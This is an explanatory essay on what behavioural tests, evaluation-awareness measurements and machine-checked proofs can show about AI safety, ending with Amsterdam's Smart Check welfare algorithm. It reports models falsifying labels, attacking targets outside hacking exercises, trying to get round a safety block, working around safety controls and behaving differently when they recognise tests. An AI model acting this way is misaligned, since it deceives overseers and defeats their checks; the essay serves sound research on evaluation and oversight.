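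The theorem also assumes that the system learns after each action whether that action was a violation. In the software test, the researchers knew because they had asked for the flaws, and flaws that the model introduced by accident didn't count. In the game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent and also identified the violations, using the benchmark's categories, such as stealing and deception. An action counted as a violation only if it was worse than the least bad option, so if every option involved the same amount of stealing, the stealing didn't count.

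Overman and Bayati show that random errors in these judgements matter little in the long run if they average to zero. They acknowledge that in practice the judgements may be rare or come from a fallible judge. If the judge never recognises one kind of deception, λ falls each time the agent uses it, as if the action had been safe. The agent could use this deception in half of its actions while the recorded violation rate stayed at 5%.

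## What passing a behavioural test shows about a language model

Developers of language models usually use a simpler criterion than Overman and Bayati's. They test a model before release, count how often it behaves badly, and check that the rate is below a threshold. In many tests they see no bad behaviour.

If a model fails each test independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

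(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. But over a billion uses, a rate of 3 in 10,000 could still mean 300,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure. Navaie notes that commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but doesn't propose this figure for AI, where the data needed to set such a target don't exist.

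### Test cases and real use

The calculation assumes that the tester draws test cases in the same way that real use will. Suppose long conversations make up 10% of use but only 1% of the 10,000 tests. The tester has seen only 100 long conversations, so the model could fail in up to 3% of long conversations in real use. That alone would allow three million failures in a billion uses, ten times the original bound.

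The wording of a test can matter just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a test by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception. Astra had to label data for a simulated research project, and it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. On its own, the second result would put an upper limit of 0.015% on the rate, less than a tenth of the 0.17% measured with the other prompt. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar difference in simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

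Repeating a test many times doesn't make up for a lack of variety. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model working on a very hard hacking problem could instead steal the answer from nearby infrastructure. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI had planted only two services for a model to attack, and acknowledges that the result is limited evidence about other tasks. If those two services were a random sample of all the systems a model might attack, the exact formula with n = 2 would give an upper bound of 78% on the share that Astra attacks.

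OpenAI came closer to sampling real use by testing Astra on 54,218 tasks that its employees had previously given to its coding agent. Astra continued each task with simulated tools, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 tasks (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence than invented scenarios provide, although OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from its customers'.

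### Different models with the same test results

Even a perfect sample of users' requests may mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, describes a model by its policy

π(a | h, z)

which is the probability of response a after conversation h, given any information z that the model has about whether it is in a test. Suppose two models have the same policy throughout a finite set of tests but different policies elsewhere. The probability of a test transcript depends only on how the tester chooses each message and how the model chooses each response. Both models therefore produce every possible set of results with the same probability, and no analysis of the results can distinguish them.

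Two models can pass the same behavioural test even though one avoids harm everywhere and the other only in the tested conversations. Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability*. A good result therefore shows only that the model belongs to a class that includes both. Unlike general results that no procedure can verify every program, this theorem concerns only what testers can infer from behaviour, so it doesn't rule out learning more by examining the model's internals.

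The theorem assumes that testing is finite, that models can respond to signs that they are being tested, and that two models exist which behave the same in the tests but differently elsewhere. The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and the proof would work without the second. Like the hidden-trigger argument in *The Alignment Trap*, the theorem shows that a bad model could pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce one.

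The 3/n bound holds if the model can't recognise tests, because a tester who samples from real use will then see failures as often as users do. A model that can recognise tests might pass any number of them and still fail in real use.

The assumptions are more plausible for some systems than for others. Testing a language model is always finite, because nobody can try every conversation. But a tester could try every possible set of answers to a short multiple-choice questionnaire that produces a risk score, and those answers would contain no sign of a test. The assumption that the system can recognise a test is doubtful for small or older language models and much more plausible for the newest ones.

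Santos-Grueiro's own demonstrations leave this question open. In the first, simulated agents cross a grid containing lava and a bridge. The bridge had guardrails in every test but in only half of the layouts used afterwards. One agent always took a safe path, while the other took a shortcut where guardrails were missing. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. Outside the tests, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. The tests missed this difference mainly because of a sampling error, since a few test layouts without guardrails would have exposed the second agent.

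In the second demonstration, a small Llama model learned to give one harmless label when a notice described an evaluation and another when the notice described real use. It gave the right label every time with the original notices, but only 15.9% of the time with reworded ones. It had apparently learned to respond to particular phrases rather than to recognise a test.

### Measurements of test recognition

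In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether an interaction served a real need or assessed the model. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that classified it as a test. Because the best questions differed between models, they chose up to five for each model from a list of 20.

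They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 transcripts and nine models. Its highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

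These figures partly reflect the models' response to writing style, because the models tended to judge conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini. A model that can answer the question when asked also might not consider it unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, but only if the models answered honestly.

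An AUROC also limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use. Suppose a model fails 5% of tests and 25% of real tasks. Someone who sees one transcript of each kind could guess that a failure indicates the real one, and toss a coin if both or neither contain a failure. This person would be right 60% of the time. A model's actions can't depend on information it doesn't have, so if A is the best AUROC that anyone could achieve from everything the model sees,

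failure rate in use − failure rate in tests ≤ 2A − 1

Santos-Grueiro proves a related bound. If tests and use look identical, A is 0.5 and the two rates must be equal. If A is 0.89, the rates could differ by up to 78 percentage points, although the bound doesn't imply that they do.

The formula also shows how realistic a test must be to rule out rare failures. OpenAI gave a model pairs of transcripts, one real and one from its simulation of employees' tasks, and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even if nothing could tell them apart more reliably, the failure rates in the simulation and in real use could still differ by up to 15 percentage points, over 200 times the 0.063% failure rate that OpenAI measured.

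Other researchers have counted how often models recognise a test without being asked directly whether they are in one. The first four rows below are based on what models wrote in their reasoning, and the last two on readings of their internal activity.

| Model | Tests | Share showing recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Apollo's tests for scheming | up to one-third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Anthropic's tests during training | rose from 20% to 80% |
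| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | the same | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum effort |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Anthropic's automated audit | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) | the same | 43% |

Apollo tested Astra for only three days and concluded that, because the model so often recognised the tests, its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had withheld the full results because the model had often recognised the tests. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 described recognition as "not always verbalized".

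The figures for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 avoid that problem. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's recognition of the test to a specific choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The omission is serious because the 43% could include choices that made the model look either better or worse.

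In one small experiment, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut and, in some runs, told them that the task was part of a benchmark (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Telling them reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but hardly affected Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). peralice calls the results very tentative, and the experiment used only one task and relied on telling the models explicitly that they were being tested. For Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier model, Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects", even though its internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use.

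A model can also behave worse in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Astra often considered whether the institute's hacking exercises were simulated. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they aren't real, the exercises overstate the danger. The institute was still investigating this possibility when OpenAI published the results.

### What tests still show

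Testing is still useful, as Santos-Grueiro emphasises. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is safe, a 40% chance that it misbehaves in 1% of all conversations, and a 10% chance that it misbehaves only outside tests. A model that misbehaves in 1% of conversations would almost never pass 1,000 tests. If the model passes them all, the probability that it is safe rises to 83%, and the remaining 17% is the chance that it misbehaves only outside tests. That is a large gain for little effort, but more tests of the same kind can't raise the probability above 83%.

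Failures are informative too. The institute's exercises exposed behaviour that OpenAI could then investigate, even though Astra often suspected a simulation.

Navaie argues that researchers should treat safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, a standard from the philosophers Karl Popper and Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Ten thousand tests without a failure are a severe test of the claim that a model fails less than 3 times in 10,000. They are a weak test of the claim that it fails less than once in a million, because a model that fails once in 100,000 times would still have a 90% chance of passing them all. If the model can recognise every test, the results don't show whether it would behave equally well outside testing.

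OpenAI took some steps to make its testing more severe. It built several tests after Astra's training had finished, and also ran them on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, after a second model blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs at maximum effort. This shows that the test can detect the failure, and Astra never tried. But the test might still miss the failure in Astra, which was more likely to express recognition that it was being tested in the simulation of employees' tasks (9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol). When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model expressed this recognition, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, though the models may have recognised the test in some of the remaining cases without saying so.

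A more severe test of consistency would use many tasks and, as peralice did, keep the task the same while varying the signs that it is a test. In a statement of research priorities with over 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations that still work when a model can recognise them.

Evidence from a model's internal workings could help distinguish models that give the same answers. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers found internal activity associated with recognising tests and changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or suppressing it. A tester could suppress that activity and check whether misbehaviour increases, which would provide the kind of estimate cheema wants. But outsiders usually can't do this with commercial models because companies don't give them access to the internal activity. Santos-Grueiro also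 warns that researchers don't yet know how to tell internal features that reflect robust alignment from those that reflect superficial rules.

Developers can also monitor real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring within the company found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. This figure includes only what the monitor detected.

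## Machine-checked proofs and whether they say what was meant

A test samples a system's behaviour, but a proof covers every case its statement describes, including cases nobody thought to test. Because long proofs often contain mistakes, mathematicians and programmers increasingly write them in languages such as Lean so that a computer can check them. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, no matter how long the proof is or who wrote it.

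The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what was intended. This matters more now that AI systems do much of the translation from ordinary mathematical text into Lean (called autoformalisation), because people may rely on a formal statement that nobody has read closely.

### Three versions of one theorem

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean versions of a textbook theorem, "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included. In each version, K is a compact set and f is continuous on it.

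| | Extra condition | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K is not empty | There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | Faithful |
| B | none | Same as A | False |
| C | K is not empty | For every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | Trivially true |

Version B fails when K is empty, because there is no x to choose. Version C swaps the order of two phrases, which allows a different x for each y, so choosing x = y proves it. It holds even where the theorem doesn't apply, as with the function f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, which has no maximum there.

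All three versions are well-formed Lean. Someone who tries to prove B will fail and may notice the mistake, but the kernel accepts a proof of C as readily as a proof of A. B is also the most literal translation. The English sentence omits the condition that the set is nonempty, because mathematicians take that for granted, so a faithful translator has to add it.

The same swap could ruin a safety rule. Suppose a robot's designers want it to obey every stop order within a single time limit. If the translator writes instead that each stop order has its own time limit within which the robot obeys it, the robot can take a minute to obey the first order, an hour to obey the second and a year to obey the third.

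### What audits have found

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examines miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of 488 competition problems, each written in both English and Lean. The two versions didn't match for more than half of the problems, and 16 problems were impossible to prove as written. Many of the Lean versions were easier than the originals, for example because they left out part of the question or covered only non-negative numbers.

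They also tested AI translators on the same problems. A language model judged whether each translation was faithful, and so did people who knew Lean. For the half of the benchmark that researchers use for final tests, the results were:

| Translator | Attempts per problem | Faithful according to the AI judge | Faithful according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
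| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | up to 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With one attempt, the AI judge accepted fewer translations than the people did. With 128 attempts, it approved nearly everything, while the people still rejected 37% of Herald's translations and 9% of Kimina's. This is probably because each further attempt gives a fallible judge another chance to accept a bad translation. A judge that accepts 3% of bad translations has about a 98% chance of accepting at least one out of 128, if its mistakes are independent.

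The published scores overstated how well the systems would work together. A translator rated about 97% accurate and a prover rated 70.8% should together solve roughly 69% of the problems from the English text. Ospanov and colleagues found that such a combination solved 34.8%, partly because of bad translations and partly because faithful translations were harder to prove than the benchmark's simplified versions.

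A larger audit, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), ran automatic checks on five benchmarks in 13 variants, with about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, but some are false alarms, and because the variants overlap, the same defect can be counted more than once. In 398 cases the computer certified the fault, for instance by finding numbers for which the "theorem" is false. Half of these certified faults seem to come from a single benchmark, ProverBench, which introduces some statements as axioms that a prover can cite without proving them.

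Many of the warnings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Every operation must return a value, so dividing by zero gives 0, and subtracting 3 from 2 also gives 0 when both are natural numbers. Suppose a safety rule requires that a drone's battery charge minus the energy it uses never fall below zero. If the translator declares both quantities as natural numbers, the rule can be proved for every drone, including one that runs out of charge and crashes.

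These defects can distort a benchmark score in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 problems with certified faults, none of which two AI provers had solved. After the corrections, one prover solved three of them and the other solved two. Other defects make problems too easy. The AI system Aristotle solved the Lean version of an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by finding a trivial proof. The Lean version turned out to be weaker than what Erdős had asked, which nobody had noticed until then.

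Sometimes the fault was in Lean itself. Before version 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success even though the kernel had not checked a proof, and at least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and a stricter checking program now exists. Mistranslations are harder to fix because no program has direct access to what the author meant.

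### Can anything check the translation?

Mohammad and Sheikh propose a tool that generates statements that should follow from the English theorem, and others that should not, and tests whether they follow from the Lean version. On a benchmark of deliberately altered theorems, it caught 89.6% of the unfaithful versions and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. An AI judge caught 63.3% at the same false alarm rate, and trying to prove each statement caught 41.2%. When the researchers used the tool to choose among several translations by a leading AI system, the share of unfaithful translations fell from 19.4% to 10.3%.

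This is a real improvement, but one in ten is still high for anything people will treat as proved. The tool also depends on a language model to predict what should follow from the English.

One of the paper's examples shows how subtle the errors can be. The theorem is that a homomorphism between groups is injective if its kernel is trivial. This means that if a map respects the group operation and sends only the neutral element to the neutral element, it never sends two different elements to the same one. The AI translation replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. The tool accepted this, and Mohammad and Sheikh treat it as a difference of convention that doesn't affect what can be proved. But the monoid version is false. A counterexample is the map from the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, ... under addition that sends 0 to "none" and every other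 number to "some". It respects addition, since a sum is "none" exactly when both parts are, and it sends only 0 to the neutral element, "none", but it sends both 1 and 2 to "some".

Human auditors make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrongly say that a textbook theorem about linear maps needs its condition that the space is finite-dimensional, and they present a Lean exercise that omits this condition as defective. The theorem holds in any number of dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library assumes, so the Lean version departs from the textbook's wording but is true and more general.

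In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, quote several Lean experts who responded. One looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalised, and could not find one without a fatal error. The experts were commenting on particular books, so their remarks don't give an error rate for the whole project. But Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI systems, and those checks missed errors that people found quickly.

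### The Navier–Stokes proof

Even if the formal statement of a theorem is faithful, its Lean proof may differ from the proof that people read. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the most famous open questions in mathematics was whether their solutions can "blow up", with quantities such as velocity growing without limit in a finite time. In 2026 OpenAI proved that they can, and published a written paper and a Lean proof, describing the Lean files as formalisations of the results in the paper.

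Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that some of the paper's intermediate results are stronger than anything the Lean code establishes. One of them concerns an equation of the form Nφ = F, where N is a certain combination of derivatives, and limits the size of the solution φ:

written paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

checked code: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖φ‖ₘ is the largest value that φ or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, and C and K are constants. The paper's limit uses four more derivatives of F than of φ, and the code's limit uses five. If F is a sine wave that repeats 100 times across a unit interval, each derivative is about 628 times as large as the one before, so the checked limit is weaker by roughly that factor, apart from the constants.

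The stronger bound is probably true, since the paper's short argument for it appears sound. Solving the equation multiplies the part of F with frequency k by at most about 1 + |k|, and the four extra derivatives supply a factor of about (1 + |k|)⁻⁴. The remaining factors of (1 + |k|)⁻³ have a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions, which is all the argument requires. But readers' confidence in the bound comes from following this argument, and the Lean code adds nothing to it. In a second example, the code proves a different bound on a quantity involving pressure, by a substantially different method.

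Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge that neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the Lean check doesn't certify the written proof, so mathematicians should review that proof as carefully as any other. Someone who used the paper's four-derivative bound in another problem would be relying entirely on the written argument.

They also give an example of how a check can hide a mistake. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of this, which wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 that product is −1, whereas the polynomial is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily conclude that the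 original argument was right.

An AI system that revises its code until the kernel accepts it can be expected to make such repairs, because any valid proof of the theorem ends the search. In teaching, they defeat the purpose of checking a student's own proof. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks students' proofs in Lean and is designed not to repair them silently. It shows students its interpretation of each step in plain language, so that they can check whether it matches what they meant.

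Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, which would take about 36 years to read at 1,000 lines a day. Lean's kernel has checked those lines, so someone who just wants to know whether the theorem is true needs to examine only the final statement and the definitions it uses. Those definitions cover little more than whole numbers and powers, but for a claim that an AI system is safe, they would have to describe the system, its surroundings and what counts as harm.

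### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless proposed that AI systems should come with guarantees of this kind. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its environment. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

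Suppose a delivery robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It stops after 0.6 seconds, having travelled 0.35 metres. If the world model caps people's speed at 2 metres per second, a person can cover at most 1.2 metres in that time. The verifier can therefore prove that a robot that brakes whenever someone comes within 1.55 metres will not hit anyone while moving. The proof is correct, but somebody running at 5 metres per second could still collide with the moving robot, because the world model excludes that speed. A heavy parcel that slides off when the robot brakes could also injure someone without violating the specification.

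The proposal allows for some of this. The world model need not be complete, but it should include every effect relevant to the specification and err on the side of caution where possible. A cautious designer would assume a faster runner, so the robot would stop more often. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that developers are still left with a problem, because they must now convince people that the world model matches reality. In this view, they might do better to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. The objection is fair, but writing the assumptions down at least lets critics challenge specific ones, such as the figure of 2 metres per second.

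### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a more detailed case against the proposal, and against a related one by Tegmark and Omohundro. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that the lander's software was free of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

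Many dangers from AI also involve living things, which are much harder to model than a spacecraft. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that machines for making DNA could come with a proof that they cannot produce anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person requires simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The measurements needed to start simulating a whole body don't exist either. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

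A reader of the essay complained that it attacks a stronger claim than the proponents had made. One of the proponents' examples was a DNA machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which doesn't require simulating anybody. This answers the objection about simulation well, since a program can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. But the proof would cover only the pathogens on the list. A new virus designed by an AI system would pass the check, and such a virus may be what people fear most.

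Omohundro replies that engineers already build safe structures without simulating every atom. Bridge designers follow rules and equations that have worked for generations, and they know when these apply. If someone translates the rules into Lean, a computer can prove that a new design follows them, even if an untrusted AI system produced the design. This would be useful, but people would trust such a bridge mainly because of the record of earlier bridges built by the same rules, and no comparable record exists for AI systems more capable than today's.

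He also points out that a proof can sometimes replace a simulation. A weight on a frictionless spring has an energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from its resting position. The energy never changes and the first term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight will stay within 10 centimetres of its resting position forever. Nobody has found a comparably simple law for the behaviour of a large neural network. Omohundro accepts that intelligent systems are hard to predict and would instead constrain them from outside. Power grids, laboratories and computer hardware would refuse any request from an AI system unless it came with a proof that the request obeys certain rules.

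This version is more plausible because it doesn't require a proof about the AI system itself. It works best for rules about the protected equipment, such as that nobody can read a cryptographic key without permission. It is much harder to write a rule that a program must not harm anything else. Innocent-looking messages might trigger an unknown bug in a distant server, and proving that they won't would require a precise description of that server.

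Dickson's last objection is that even if a proof about a DNA machine is correct, the machine's owner has to know that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes, with no faulty parts or hidden changes. Users of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Proofs about physical systems would therefore need repeated inspections, which AI companies might not allow.

### What undecidability rules out

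Results like Nayebi's, that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent is corrigible, seem to show that the whole project is impossible. Their reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish.

No program can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever disable its off switch. Suppose a verifier could. For any program P, we could build an agent that runs P, disables its off switch if P finishes, and does nothing else. The verifier's answer about this agent would reveal whether P finishes, which no program can determine for every P. The same argument works for almost any other kind of misbehaviour.

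The theorem rules out only a verifier that gives the right answer about *every* agent. If an agent and its environment have a finite number of possible states, a computer can in principle check them all. This soon becomes impractical as memory grows. With 20 yes-or-no memory cells there are about a million states, but with 300 there are more states than atoms in the observable universe.

A verifier can also refuse to approve anything it can't prove safe. It will then reject some harmless agents, but it will never approve one that breaks the formal rule. Developers can reduce these refusals by designing systems that are easier to prove safe, which is Omohundro's answer to the undecidability argument. In a small example from the talk *Provably Safe AI*, researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, used an automated method to extract an ordinary program that does the same thing, and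 proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof applies to the extracted program, so it helps only people who run that program instead of the network. Nobody has done this for a large language model. Hatfield-Dodds considered even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for existing verification tools.

Bastounis and colleagues proved a similar theorem about translation. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which some equation involving n has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1) and then states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is x + y = n, every n has a solution (x = n, y = 0), so no such smallest number exists and the statement about r is meaningless. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for an empty set. A translation that uses this function gives r = 1,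 and Lean accepts the translation.

No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether n exists, even with the help of a device that solves Turing's problem. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem. But a translator could still avoid translating meaningless sentences of this kind by demanding a proof that n exists and otherwise declining to translate, as the cautious verifier does. It would also turn down some meaningful sentences. The unfaithful translations that auditors found in benchmarks had more ordinary causes, such as missing conditions and simplified questions, and undecidability doesn't prevent people from correcting those.

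### The programme by 2026

The main attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When Dalrymple set it up in 2024, its aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs.

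The programme has since cancelled its plan to train specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary skills. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, that the £18 million reserved for that work went to verification tools instead. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

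Software is a sensible place to start, since a program's behaviour is much easier to model than a virus's. An earlier American programme showed that verified software, including the core of an operating system, could withstand attacks by teams of hackers, even when it ran on a helicopter. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that use the internet. Verifying a firewall is much easier than proving that a powerful AI system is safe, and the plan fits Dickson's prediction that formal verification would continue to improve software without guaranteeing what happens in the physical world.

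Dickson also expected AI to help more with proofs than with modelling and specification. Since then, AI has made proofs much easier to produce, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's results show. Dalrymple argues that training AI systems on verified tasks makes reward hacking harder, because a proof has to cover all cases, whereas a program can pass a set of tests by luck or cheating. That is true of the proof, but the Erdős problem shows that an AI system can still succeed by proving an easier statement than the one intended.

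Ammann recognises this problem and writes that as verification grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that help people examine specifications, for example by showing edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also treats Dickson's question about identity as unsolved, since a regulator would need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in question rather than another. Some choices in a specification are not technical. Engineers may be able to prove that a power grid's controller keeps the risk of a blackout below a certain level, but the people who depend on the grid have an interest in what that level should be, so the programme also includes research on how they could help set it.

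## Field evidence from a welfare algorithm and hiring audits

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam's welfare department developed a system called Smart Check and measured its fairness before and during use. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home. Officials wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's decision, so that investigators would examine fewer people but find problems more often. They also wanted it to avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

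The most detailed account, from 2025, comes from Lighthouse Reports, a news organisation that has investigated welfare algorithms in five European countries. The city gave Lighthouse's reporters the code and documents, ran the reporters' tests on confidential records and sent back the totals.

### The model and its criterion

Smart Check scored each application using 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The features did not include gender, nationality or age, but the developers knew that other features could correlate with them.

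The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The labels also depended on staff judgement, which the city admitted was subjective.

As its fairness criterion, the city chose an equal *false positive share*:

false positive share = people wrongly flagged in a group / everyone in the group

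Officials chose it because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and they wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, as a measure of the model's efficiency. For the first version of the model, the choice mattered:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
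| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the false discovery rate, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. By the other three measures, it treated non-Dutch applicants worse.

The city's criterion is also easier to meet than it looks, because the false positive share is a percentage of everyone in the group, including people whom the model flags correctly. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants did merit investigation. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to exactly 13.7%, the model would have met the criterion but still flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of their Dutch counterparts.

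### Passing the test

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a feature on the same investigation. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

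The developers corrected the nationality gap by reweighting the training data. As a simplified example, suppose the data contain 100 people with non-Western nationalities and 100 with Western ones, and 60 of the non-Western and 40 of the Western cases are labeled "investigation worthy". Giving each of those 60 cases a weight of 0.83 and each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 makes both groups count as 50. The developers also raise the weights of the remaining non-Western cases and lower those of the remaining Western cases. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so training is less likely to make the model rely on features that stand in for nationality.

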